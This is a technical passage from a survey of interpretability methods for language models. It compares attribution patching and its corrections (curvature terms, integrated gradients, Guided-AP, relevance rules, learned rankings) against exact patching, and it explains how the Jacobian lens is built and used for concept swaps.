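The largest term that attribution patching drops is ½ δᵀHδ. In the earlier example of y = x², the slope gave a predicted rise of 12, but the true rise was 16. The second derivative of x² is 2 and the step was 2, so the dropped term is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, which is the difference between 16 and 12.

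In a network, the curvature can come from the component itself or from anything between the component and the score. Suppose a component doubles its input, b = 2a, and a later step squares the result, so that the score is 4a². Moving a from 1 to 2 raises the score from 4 to 16, a change of 12. The slope at a = 1 is 8, so the gradient estimate of the change is 8, which is 4 too low. The component is linear, so all of the error comes from the later squaring.

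Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, conclude that in real models most of the error in gradient estimates comes from how the rest of the network responds. For neurons in three model families, they compared the curvature of the neuron's own activation function with the curvature of the final score as the neuron's input changes. The final score's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the correlation between the two was 0.04, so one is almost no help in predicting the other. When they tried to correct the estimates using only the neuron's own curvature, the error exceeded 750%, which is worse than making no correction.

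This conclusion covers only the components they tested, which were the outputs of attention heads, neurons before their activation function and, in one model, the outputs of whole feed-forward blocks. They did not test keys and queries separately, and they left AtP* out of their comparison because it works on smaller components. The 750% figure is not evidence against the softmax repair, because that repair recomputes the softmax exactly and does not use its second derivative. For keys and queries, the softmax immediately after them may still be the main source of error.

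On factual prompts, adding the second-order term to the estimate removed only 4 to 17% of the error across five models, so most of the error there has another source, such as the higher-order terms.

A component's position in the network matters in some models. Zhang and Wang measured how abruptly the curvature changes along the path of a patch. In GPT-2 small, the typical value fell steadily from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last, as one might expect when less of the network lies between the patch and the score. In Gemma-2-2B, it stayed roughly level across layers. It also matters where a neuron's value is read. Kramár and colleagues read it after the activation function, because the score is closer to linear in that value. This improves the estimate without changing the intervention.

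The normalization steps, which divide the residual stream by a multiple of its length, can make gradient estimates especially inaccurate for large patches. For example, a stream with only two numbers, (3, 4), has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8) after normalization. If a patch replaces it with (−4, 3), which also has length 5, the normalized stream becomes (−0.8, 0.6), so the true change is (−1.4, −0.2). The change predicted from the derivative at (3, 4) is (−0.8, 0.6), which is far off in the first number and has the wrong sign in the second.

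This happens because stretching or shrinking a vector does not change its normalized value, so the derivative is zero along the vector's own direction. The estimate therefore adds the new content without removing the old. If a researcher patches a whole residual stream from "The Colosseum is in" to "The Eiffel Tower is in", an estimate with this kind of error would include the gain in "Paris" but miss part of the loss of "Rome". Kramár and colleagues discuss Nanda's suggestion to treat the divisor as a constant. With 5 held fixed, the predicted change is (−7, −1)/5 = (−1.4, −0.2), which is exactly right because the two vectors have the same length. Kramár and colleagues expect the lengths to usually be similar in practice, but they left the test on residual streams to later work.

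### How far the estimates fall from the measurements

In an early comparison, Syed and colleagues studied a small four-layer transformer that completes the documentation inside Python functions. They used attribution patching to estimate the effect of each connection between components, then measured each effect by patching. The estimates were poor, explaining 27% of the variation in the measured effects (R² = 0.27). The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, which they interpreted as a sign that attribution patching overestimates effects by about a factor of two.

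The low slope mostly reflects scatter, with some effects estimated far too high and others far too low, rather than a uniform doubling. In an ordinary straight-line fit, the slope is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads. The correlation here is the square root of 0.27, or 0.52, which is close to the slope, so the spreads must be almost equal. For the outlying connections, however, Syed and colleagues had direct evidence of overestimation. They moved each activation from its clean to its corrupted value in small steps and plotted the score. The curve started steep and then flattened, as the sigmoid does between 0 and 6, so a straight line drawn from the start overshot.

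Zhang and Wang's measurements cover more models. For the five attention heads (or other components) with the largest measured effects, they reported the average error of the estimates as a percentage of the range of measured effects. The tasks were the name task (John and Mary), a year task ("The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the answer must be above 32) and factual completion.

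| Model | Names | Years | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 18% | 44% | – |
| Pythia-410M | 22% | 36% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15% | – | 42% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 7% | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 20% | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | – | – | 61% |

The error depends more on the task than on the size of the model. On the name task, it is about the same for a model with 124 million parameters as for one with 8 billion. But the name task corrupts prompts by swapping one name for another, while the other two tasks replace a word with a random one, which may change the activations more. We therefore can't tell from the table whether a larger error comes from a harder task or from a larger change in the activations.

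Attribution patching can misestimate the size of effects and still rank heads in roughly the right order. On factual prompts in Gemma-2-2B, where the error was 52%, the ranking of heads by estimate agreed fairly well with the ranking by measurement (Kendall's τ of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement). In Pythia-410M the agreement was as low as 0.35. Ranking errors do harm when they move a head across the cutoff for including it in a circuit. For the name task in GPT-2 small, Zhang and Wang kept the 20 heads with the largest estimates, and 19 of them were among the 20 with the largest measured effects. The one they missed was head 11 in layer 4, which detects that a name has already appeared. It ranked 7th by measured effect but 27th by estimate, because attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Its second-order term was 1.32 times as large as the first-order estimate.

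Averaging over more prompts will not necessarily make attribution patching more accurate. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, four components accounted for 80% of the total error in GPT-2, and a component that the method misjudged on one set of prompts tended to be misjudged in the same direction on others. Averaging shrinks random errors, but it does not remove errors that keep the same sign.

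The gradient-based estimate can be almost uncorrelated with the measured effect. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* compares the two in robot-control models. For one model, π0.5, the correlation was 0.089, statistically indistinguishable from zero. When the researchers altered the direction in the command, attribution patching predicted a larger positive effect than for any other alteration, but the measured effect was negative. For other alterations, the estimate was reasonable in early layers and increasingly too small in later ones, although the shorter path from later layers to the output would suggest the estimate should improve.

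### Exact at one input, wrong beside it

Everything so far concerns the ordinary derivative. Another linear description of a network looks very similar and answers a different question. Take y = x² at x = 3 and write it as x times x. If we freeze one of the two factors at 3 and let the other vary, we get the linear function 3x. Its value at x = 3 is 9, which is exactly right. Compare it with the line that the derivative gives, 9 + 6(x − 3), when x changes to 4:

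| | Value at x = 3 | Value at x = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| True function, x² | 9 | 16 |
| Frozen form, 3x | 9 | 12 |
| Derivative, 9 + 6(x − 3) | 9 | 15 |

The frozen form has a slope of 3, while the derivative is 6. A change in x affects both factors, so freezing one discards half of the response. The frozen slope is convenient, though, because multiplying it by the input gives the output, 3 × 3 = 9, whereas multiplying the derivative by the input gives 6 × 3 = 18.

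Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, does this to whole language models. Transformers contain many products in which one factor can be frozen. Golden freezes the divisor in each normalization step, the gate in each activation function (the non-linear factor that multiplies a linear one), and the attention weights at the values they take on a given text. Because the models he studied have no constant terms, what remains is linear in the input. The output is then the sum of each token's starting vector multiplied by a matrix for that token. He calls these matrices together the detached Jacobian, after the programming command that cuts a quantity out of the gradient calculation.

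Across models from several families, the reconstruction matched the real output with a relative error of around one part in a million, or one in a thousand at lower numerical precision. The ordinary Jacobian, multiplied by the same input, did not match. A few directions accounted for most of each matrix's effect. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". Translated into words, the leading output directions included "most" and "one", and the leading input directions included "bridge" and "Marin".

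The tiny reconstruction error confirms that the frozen pieces add up to the output, but it is no evidence about how the output would respond to a change. Similarly, infinitely many straight lines pass through the point (3, 9), but only one has the slope of the curve there. Golden states that the match holds only at the input where he computed the matrices, not in its neighbourhood, so "locally" in the title has a narrower meaning than in calculus.

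If a network uses ReLU neurons and has no constant terms, the frozen form and the derivative are the same, because each neuron's gate is either 0 or 1 and small changes to the input usually leave it unchanged. Current language models mostly use smooth gates, for which the two differ. For example, the Swish function, x × sigmoid(x), has a frozen slope of 0.73 at x = 1 and a true slope of 0.93.

Freezing the attention weights affects causal claims the most. In the John and Mary prompt, the name mover heads attend to "Mary" because earlier heads have detected that "John" appears twice. Once the attention weights are constants, the linear map attributes the answer to the word "Mary", whose information the heads copy. It omits the effect of the second "John" on where those heads attend, although replacing that "John" with "Mary" would reverse the answer. The ordinary derivative includes the route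 through the attention weights, though saturation can make that route's effect look too small. The Jacobian lens averages Jacobians of this ordinary kind over many texts.

The same caution applies to attribution graphs, which come from circuit tracing, a technique Zhang and Wang describe as attribution applied to learned features instead of raw heads or neurons. Each graph shows, for one prompt, which features contributed to which others and finally to the output. To make the contributions add up, its builders typically hold the attention weights and normalization divisors at their values from that prompt. An arrow therefore gives a feature's contribution with those values frozen. If a researcher removes the feature from the real model, later heads may attend to different words, and the graph does not include that effect.

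These effects can be large. When Tanyel and Ayvaz tested trained directions inside several models, the directions often changed the output more than patching the whole state did, even where the whole-state patch had no significant effect. They then froze every later attention pattern, measured how much of the effect vanished, and found that the extra effect came mostly through the attention weights. Because training selected these directions for large effects, an ordinary patch may depend less on this route, but a graph with frozen attention would omit it in either case.

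## Corrected estimates and how well they find causal components

Attribution patching estimates the effect of a patch from a single gradient. The most direct correction is to take gradients at several points between the original and patched activations. Other methods correct the estimates with a few exact patches, change the rules of the backward pass, or train a ranking of components instead of estimating the effect of each patch.

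### Slopes along the path

Integrated gradients, a 2017 method for working out which inputs a network relies on, averages the gradient along a straight line from the original activation to the patched one. For a patch that moves an activation from a to a + δ, the estimate is

∫₀¹ ∇S(a + tδ) · δ dt.

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, this integral equals S(a + δ) − S(a), which is exactly the measured effect. The estimate has error only because researchers approximate the integral using a finite number of points. In the sigmoid example, the patch from 6 to 0 had a measured effect of −0.498, while the estimate from the slope at 6 was −0.015. Averaging the slopes at 5, 3 and 1 (0.0066, 0.0452 and 0.1966) and multiplying by −6 gives −0.497.

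This method is an indirect way to measure a single component's effect, because running the patch gives the effect in one forward pass. Using ten points on a path takes ten backward passes, and every component needs its own path. Zhang and Wang estimate that the method takes about 25 GPU-days per task for models with 8 billion parameters or more.

In practice, researchers usually move all the components, or the whole input, along the path together. Ten points then take ten passes in total, but the scores measure something different. For example, S = x₁ × x₂ is an AND gate. When both inputs move from 0 to 1, the gradient at the point (t, t) is (t, t), so each input gets an average of 0.5. The two scores add up to the total change of 1, yet restoring either input alone leaves S at 0. The OR gate, S = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, has the gradient (1 − t, 1 − t) on the same path, so its inputs also get 0.5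 each, although restoring either one alone gives 1. Joint integrated gradients therefore give both gates the same scores. They divide the total change among the components, and a component's share need not match the effect of patching it.

### Adding curvature

Zhang and Wang still consider one component at a time, but they add the second-order term that attribution patching drops, ½ δᵀHδ. They compute Hδ as a Hessian-vector product, which avoids building the full Hessian, a matrix that would be enormous. A first backward pass gives the gradient, and a second, through the dot product of that gradient with δ, gives Hδ.

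The same term yields a warning signal, the reliability score:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |∇S · δ|).

The score divides the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate. A score near 0 means that curvature at the starting point barely matters, while a score near 1 means that it could change the estimate's size or even its sign.

For the sigmoid patch from 6 to 0, the first-order estimate is −0.015 and the second-order term is −0.044, so the score is about 3 and the warning is justified. Adding the second-order term only brings the estimate to −0.059, because the curve is almost flat at 6 and its slope and curvature there barely reflect the drop closer to 0. The multi-step version splits the patch into K equal steps and recomputes the slope and curvature at the start of each. Two steps give −0.338 and three give −0.449, while the true effect is −0.498. For smooth functions, Zhang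 and Wang prove an error bound that shrinks as 1/K².

The score fails for the reverse patch, from 0 to 6. A sigmoid has no curvature at its midpoint, so the score and the correction are both 0, and the estimate stays at 1.5, three times the true effect. More steps would help here too, giving 0.70 with two and 0.55 with three. But a researcher who corrects only the components with high scores would not correct this one.

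Zhang and Wang used the score to look for estimates that were off by more than 50% among 3,600 attention heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components and caught 89% of the bad estimates, but only 36% of the flagged components had bad estimates. The score worked much better once they excluded the quarter of components with the smallest patches or the smallest true effects.

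The corrections gave uneven results. The table covers the five components with the largest measured effects and uses the same error measure as the earlier comparison.

| Model and task | Gradient only | Curvature, 1 step | Curvature, 5 steps | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18% | 12% | 3% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 15% | 6% | 3% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 20% | 8% | 4% | – |
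| Pythia-410M, names | 22% | 47% | 18% | 17% |
| GPT-2 small, years | 44% | 34% | 23% | 33% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 52% | 43% | 41% | 41% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 61% | 57% | 57% | – |

On the name task, five steps remove most of the error in three of the four models. In Pythia-410M, the patches are so large that a single curvature step overshoots and doubles the error. On factual prompts, no method removes much of the error. Better estimates improve the choice of components on the year task in GPT-2 small, where the overlap with the five heads with the largest measured effects rises from 70% to 83%.

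Integrated gradients should converge on the measured effect as the number of points along the path grows, but on the name task in Pythia-410M its remaining error was 17% with 10 points and 19% with about 40. Too few points therefore can't be the whole explanation. The intervention that the gradient describes may differ slightly from the patch that produced the measurement, in which case adding points would not remove the error.

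A more basic objection is that correcting one component's estimate takes a forward pass and two backward passes, while patching the component takes one forward pass and measures the effect exactly. Patching is therefore still the better choice for a short list of suspicious heads. With five steps, Zhang and Wang's correction matches or beats integrated gradients for the same compute, and it is the only second-order correction they found feasible for models of 8 billion parameters or more. The reliability score needs the same Hessian-vector product as the one-step correction, so it saves compute mainly when it is used to decide which components get the multi-step version.

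### Getting more out of a few exact patches

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, a follow-up by the same two researchers with Minxing Zheng, introduces Guided-AP, which uses a limited number of exact patches to correct gradient estimates. The method relies on the errors of many components sharing a sign on a given prompt. It sorts the neurons of a layer by the size of their gradient estimates, divides them into eight equal groups, and patches a few neurons from each. It then uses the median error in this sample to correct the estimate for every neuron it doesn't patch. If the sampled errors are −0.04, −0.03, −0.03, −0.02 and +0.5, the median is −0.03, whereas the outlier raises the mean to +0.08. The remaining exact patches go to the neurons with the largest estimates.

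For the same running time, Guided-AP had a lower average error than patching only the largest estimates. With 256 patches per layer in Gemma-2-9B, whose layers have 14,336 neurons, the error was 17 to 26% lower across three tasks. In Qwen3-32B it was 14 to 18% lower. The correction needs a representative sample of neurons, and computing it from those with the largest estimates instead raised the error in eight of nine settings. Guided-AP and patching only the largest estimates both found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects, so the improvement is in the many small effects and matters less to someone who only wants to find the largest ones.

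Guided-AP can also learn a separate correction for each attention head from earlier prompts and apply it to that head's average effect on new prompts. On factual prompts, this reduced the error in the averages by 75 to 79% in two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, without any patching on the new prompts. On the name task in Qwen2.5-7B, the same procedure increased the error by 52%, probably because the calibration patched heads on the prompts where their estimates were largest, and a head's errors on those prompts may not be typical of its errors on others.

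Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, proposes changing several components in one run and working out their separate effects afterwards. The measurements take the form

y = Ax + w.

Each row of A lists how far one run pushes each component, x holds the unknown effects, y holds the observed changes in the score, and w holds the part of those changes that a simple sum of effects misses. A run that changes only heads 2 and 5, by amounts a₂ and a₅, gives a₂x₂ + a₅x₅. This sum isn't enough to find either effect separately, but runs that change other combinations of components supply more equations.

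If few components matter, a researcher can measure their effects in fewer runs than there are components. Suppose only one of seven components has an effect. Number them 1 to 7 in binary, and in each of three runs patch the components that have a 1 in the first, second or third digit. If the score moves in the first and third runs only, the component is 101, or number 5, and the size of the movement is its effect. Real cases are less simple, but the approach also worked in a small transformer that Erramilli trained on sequences from hidden Markov models (random processes with an unobserved state). Of 32 places in the network, each a layer and a token position, four accounted for 98% of the total squared effect. Twelve runs that patched several places at once gave effects that correlated at 0.989 with those from patching all 32 places separately. A fitting method that didn't assume that few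 places matter needed 32 runs to predict the effects of new combinations equally well.

Joint runs can also be used to rescale gradient estimates. At the larger of two intervention sizes, the gradient explained 82% of the variation in new joint runs. Multiplying every estimate by a single fitted factor raised this to 96%, and eight runs were nearly enough to fit it. The correction works here because saturation shrank the true responses by a fairly uniform factor.

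If two components have an effect only together, as in an AND gate, both of their entries in x are 0, and no multiplier can correct them. Adding an unknown for each pair solves this, but 64 components have 2,016 pairs. Erramilli therefore recommends adding pairs only when the simpler map fails to predict new combinations. Of the three cross-group pairs that Erramilli tested in the name circuit of GPT-2 small, the one between the name movers and the heads that oppose them improved the predictions most. For refusals in Qwen-2.5-7B, a corrected map without pairs explained 98% of the variation, and adding pairs gave no detectable improvement.

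### Changing the rules of the backward pass

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output score and divides it among the inputs of each operation, layer by layer, by fixed rules. *RelP* (2025) puts the resulting coefficients into the attribution patching formula in place of the gradient, so the cost stays about the same. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, use a gradient modified in the same way and name three rules for transformers:

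- The identity rule replaces a neuron's slope with its output divided by its input, which is the frozen slope from before. The Swish function is 0 at 0, so this ratio gives the exact change in the neuron's output when its input drops to 0.
- The half rule covers products, as in attention and gated feed-forward blocks, and gives each factor half of the credit. For 3 × 3, the factors get 4.5 each, which adds up to 9. Multiplying each factor by its ordinary derivative gives 9 each and counts the output twice.
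- The LayerNorm rule treats the divisor in a normalization step as a constant.

All three rules divide up the output instead of using its response to a small change. This can bring an estimate closer to the effect of a large patch, for which the local slope is often misleading, but it isn't guaranteed to. In Llama 3.2 (3B), Ernst and colleagues took the 16 neurons with the highest modified-gradient estimates for an English-to-French task and intervened on a random sample of them. Some of these neurons lowered the logit of the correct word, and pairs of neurons interacted, so the best intervention strength differed between neurons.

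*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) introduces a related method called GIM and attributes part of the problem to self-repair inside attention. Suppose a head attends equally to two positions that carry the same information. Lowering one attention score shifts weight to the other position, so the head's output hardly changes and the gradient for each score is close to zero, even though the two positions together have a large effect. In the backward pass, GIM freezes the normalization divisors, normalizes the gradients, and computes the softmax gradient at a higher temperature, dividing the scores by a constant first to make the weights more even. In the sigmoid example, a temperature of 2 raises the slope at 6 from 0.0025 to 0.023.

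GIM achieved state-of-the-art results at finding circuits in its own paper's evaluation. Zhang and Wang tested its estimates of single-component effects and found them significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. In GPT-2 small on the name task, GIM's error was 55%, compared with 18% for the plain gradient. These results are compatible because when two components back each other up, patching either one alone has little effect, and an accurate estimate of that effect is near zero. A method for finding circuits should still rank both components highly, so GIM gives them scores higher than the effects of patching each one alone.

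### Training a ranking

Each method entered in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark scores a model's components or the connections between them. The benchmark keeps the top 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and so on, up to half of the model, replaces everything else with its values on a counterfactual input, and records the normalised logit difference, which is 1 for the full model. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues) defines two summaries of these values. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under their curve over circuit size, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so it is lowest for circuits that behave like the whole model, including its mistakes.

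The benchmark scores an ordering of components by what happens when many of them change at once, not by how close each estimate comes to a measured effect. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for exact patching of every connection as well as for estimates. In GPT-2 small on the name task, exact patching had a CPR of 2.30 and integrated gradients 1.85. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, integrated gradients did better on both tasks with a comparison, scoring 1.63 against 1.21 on names and 1.16 against 0.85 on multiple-choice questions. In that model, the more accurate measurement of single effects gave the worse ordering, presumably because a circuit depends on interactions that single patches miss.

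Conversely, Syed and colleagues' gradient estimates explained only 27% of the variation in measured effects, but found circuits better than an earlier search that used exact patches. More accurate estimates don't necessarily find better circuits, so a low average error from Guided-AP doesn't guarantee a faithful circuit.

On real tasks, gradients integrated along a path have generally beaten single gradients. The evidence for this is weaker on one model in the benchmark whose true connections are known because researchers trained the circuit into it. A method that can't separate the true connections from the rest would score 0.5 there. The plain gradient scored 0.73, and the two versions of integrated gradients scored 0.71 and 0.81. *RelP* also does well on real tasks. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that it had the best CMD on three tasks in Llama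 3.1 and the second-best on the other two.

Since September 2026 or earlier, a method that learns the ordering directly has led the leaderboard. In Matryoshka Attribution, Arora and colleagues give every component a score and then train the scores by gradient descent. One training step works as follows:

1. Draw a random budget k, the number of components to keep.
2. Turn each score s into a weight between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid of s + c, choosing c so that the weights add up to k.
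3. Run the model with each component set to a mixture of its own value and its counterfactual value, in the proportion given by its weight.
4. Adjust the scores so that the model keeps its original answer more reliably.

With scores of 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives weights of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and a budget of 2 gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every weight grows with the budget, so larger circuits contain the smaller ones, and one set of scores covers all sizes. Arora and colleagues prove that one step of simple training reproduces, on average, a form of joint integrated gradients. Further training moves the scores away from that starting point, based on how the model behaves when many components change together.

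Matryoshka Attribution had an average CPR of 5.6 across models and tasks on the benchmark's secret test set, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. Its lead ranged from 46% to 343% across combinations of model and task. An average of 5.6 means that the circuits favour the right answer several times more strongly than the full model does, because they leave out components that work against it. Their CMD must therefore be at least about 4.6, where 0 is best and a random ordering gets about 0.7. The circuits identify the parts that support the behaviour well, but they reproduce the full model poorly.

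Arora and colleagues criticize CPR, even though their method leads on it. Very high values at some circuit sizes can hide poor ones at others. CPR also weights sizes linearly, so circuits with a tenth of the model or less, the ones researchers most want to find, cover only a tenth of the range. Circuits larger than half the model are enough to give a random ordering a score of about 0.25. Arora and colleagues propose an alternative called compactness, which measures how often the circuit still favors the right answer, averaged over circuit size on a logarithmic scale. On this measure, Matryoshka Attribution beats integrated gradients for some types of component and falls slightly behind for others. It moves ahead if training samples small budgets more often.

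### An impossibility theorem and the reply to it

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large family of attribution methods can do no better than guessing about how a model responds near a given input. Their features are a model's inputs, but an activation is an input to the rest of the network, so the argument carries over. It has four premises:

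1. The method is complete. Its scores for all the features add up to the model's output minus its average output on some baseline, such as an all-zero input.
2. The method is linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.
3. The baseline extends beyond the neighbourhood that the question is about.
4. The class of possible models is rich enough to contain any chosen behaviour inside the neighbourhood, joined to straight pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

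Integrated gradients and SHAP both satisfy the first two premises. SHAP averages a feature's contribution over all the orders in which the features can be added. For any two behaviours near the input, such as the output rising with the feature and the output falling with it, the theorem states that no test based only on the feature's score can tell them apart better than random guessing across all models in the class.

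The proof uses models that differ near the input but get the same score. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, let model A output x. Let model B rise in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1.1 at x = 0.9, then fall with slope −1 to 1 at x = 1. Both models go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so integrated gradients give the feature a score of 1 in both. But the ordinary gradient at the input is 1 for A and −1 for B, so a small increase in x raises A's output and lowers B's. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the ordinary gradient always succeeds if the neighbourhood is small enough.

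The score of 1 is still correct as a measure of how much the output changes between the baseline and the input. A patch measures the same change, so the theorem doesn't contradict the exactness of integrated gradients along one component's own path. The theorem does rule out using a patch effect, or an estimate of one, to predict the effect of a slight increase in the activation.

Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to think the worst-case theorem matters in practice. For a simple family of curves with random coefficients, they prove that the sign of the score is wrong between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained networks on eight standard datasets and found that SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would help and whether the output was sensitive to it. Simpler local methods such as the gradient could do better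 on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

Arora and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't apply to Matryoshka Attribution. The method learns an ordering, which adding a constant to every score doesn't change, so the scores don't have to add up to anything and the first premise fails. Their main argument, though, is that Bilodeau and colleagues themselves called for methods that directly optimise the task, which Matryoshka Attribution does by training against a chosen loss.

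The reply removes the proof of failure, but only experiments can show whether the method succeeds. The evidence is how well it performs when the benchmark intervenes on new prompts. This tests the task in the loss, which is to keep the model's answer while other components take their counterfactual values. It doesn't test how the model would respond to a slight increase in one component. Bilodeau and colleagues advise stating the question precisely and then querying the model repeatedly. For a single component, that usually means running the intervention at each size of interest, with one forward pass per size.

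## The Jacobian lens and its test by intervention

Each gradient described so far is for one prompt and one score. The Jacobian lens averages derivatives over many texts into one matrix per layer, which researchers use to translate an activation into words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They used derivatives to find directions in the residual stream and interventions to check whether the model uses them.

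### Building the lens

Take the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t, and call it h. A small change to h spreads through the later layers and alters the final-layer state at position t and at every position after it. For each of these positions t′, a Jacobian gives the response of the final state to the change. A text of 128 tokens has 8,256 pairs of a source position and a same-or-later target position, and so 8,256 Jacobians per layer. Gurnee and colleagues average over the source positions, the target positions and a thousand texts of this length, which resemble the model's training data:

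J_ℓ = average over t, t′ ≥ t and texts of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

A backward pass that starts from one coordinate of the final state, at every position at once, sums the effects on all later positions and gives one row of each layer's matrix, so there is no need to compute the Jacobians one by one. Each text therefore takes as many backward passes as the residual stream has coordinates.

To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's own last steps, the final normalization and the unembedding matrix W_U:

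lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the top few tokens form a short list of words. A token's lens vector is its row in the product W_U J_ℓ. Leaving aside the normalization, the token's score is the dot product of its lens vector with h.

Averaging keeps the responses that are consistent across texts. Suppose that raising one coordinate of h by 1 changes the "basketball" coordinate of the final state by 0.9, 1.1 and 1.0 in three texts, while raising another changes it by 4, −3 and −1. The averages are 1.0 and 0. The second coordinate has the larger effect in two of the three texts, but it disappears from the lens because its effect depends on what the text is about. Gurnee and colleagues do this deliberately, to separate the model's general tendency to say a word from the particular use it makes of a concept in one text.

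The order of the steps also matters. *REVEAL* (2026) points out that averaging the Jacobians of the residual stream differs from averaging the derivatives of the logits, because the derivative of the normalization step depends on the text.

The readout also differs from the first-order estimates described earlier. Those multiply a derivative by a change, whereas the lens multiplies J_ℓ by the whole activation, as if it were a change from zero. That change is far too large for a derivative-based estimate to be accurate. The word list is therefore a hypothesis about what the activation encodes and does not predict the effect of removing it.

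### Why a derivative and not a fitted map

The logit lens (2020) applies the final normalization and the unembedding directly to a middle-layer state. This is equivalent to setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix, which assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates. The assumption is reasonable near the output but less so in earlier layers. The tuned lens corrects the coordinates with a linear map and a constant term for each layer, trained so that the lens's output matches the model's final prediction.

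On a prompt where the model has to work out "Mars" to reach the answer "red", the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successively higher layers. The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red", but gave meaningless fragments in the lower layers. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards. Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts with a known, unspoken intermediate concept. The Jacobian lens ranked that concept highest on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. It was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next word through most of the network, which they regard as an advantage because a lens that predicts the answer well tends to hide the steps before it.

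The researchers who later replicated the lens on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba, give an argument for why the derivative behaves differently from regression. Regression finds the best prediction of the final state given that the activation contains a concept such as "basketball", and that prediction includes everything later layers usually compute from the concept. A derivative measures the effect of making the concept very slightly stronger. That change is too small to switch on the neurons that would do the further processing, so the derivative shows what is in the state now.

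For example, suppose a neuron adds max(0, x − 1) units of "stadium", where x is the strength of "basketball" in the state. In 99 texts out of 100, x is 0 and the neuron is off. In the remaining text, x is 5 and the neuron adds 4. A regression line has a slope of 0.8, so a regression-based lens would show a lot of "stadium" in any state with "basketball" in it. The derivative is 0 in the 99 texts and 1 in the other, so it averages 0.01. Averaging matters as much as the small size of the nudge, because the derivative is 1 in the text where the neuron is already on.

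The argument depends on how the states are distributed. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, apply an identity from statistics to the lens. If the states h follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and the later state is a function f of h, then

average Jacobian of f = Cov(f(h), h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

The right-hand side is the slope of the best linear regression, so the two methods would give the same map if the states were Gaussian. The slopes in the example differ so much because the strength of "basketball" is far from Gaussian. In Qwen3-8B, the gap between the average Jacobian and the regression slope shrank towards the output, as did the error that any linear map makes by ignoring curvature. Yan and colleagues think these two errors are why the lens gives mostly noise in early layers.

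The identity also treats the later state as a function of h alone. In a transformer, the later state depends on the states at other tokens too, and these vary together with h. If a score equals h + 2c, where c is a state at another token that rises by 1 on average when h rises by 1, regressing the score on h gives a slope of 3. The derivative with respect to h is 1 because it holds c fixed. So the two maps could differ even if every state were Gaussian.

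### From reading to writing

A lens vector is the gradient of a word's score, averaged over texts, so a small step along it raises that score more, on average, than a step of the same length in any other direction. Researchers can therefore also use it to intervene on an activation, by adding it, removing it, or exchanging it for another word's vector.

The exchange is called a lens-coordinate swap. Let v_s be the lens vector of the concept to take out and v_t that of the concept to put in, and let V be the matrix with these two columns. The swap is

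c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, gives the amount of each vector in the activation even when the two vectors aren't orthogonal, and σ swaps the two numbers in c. Let v_s = (1, 0, 0), v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (4.6, 0.8, 7). The activation contains 4 units of v_s and 1 unit of v_t, because 4 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (4.6, 0.8, 0). After the swap it contains 1 unit of v_s and 4 of v_t, so h′ = (3.4, 3.2, 7). The third component is outside the plane of the two vectors, so it doesn't change.

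Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens ranked it highly in the middle layers. When they swapped the "spider" and "ant" coordinates at every token position, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

A swap changes the activations by a finite step, and its effect is measured directly. The lens only supplies the two directions used in the swap. The swap doesn't use J_ℓ to predict how far the answer will move, so its success doesn't show that the derivative is numerically accurate. The change from 8 to 6 is a measured result even if the derivative is inaccurate.

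### Swapping concepts in Claude models

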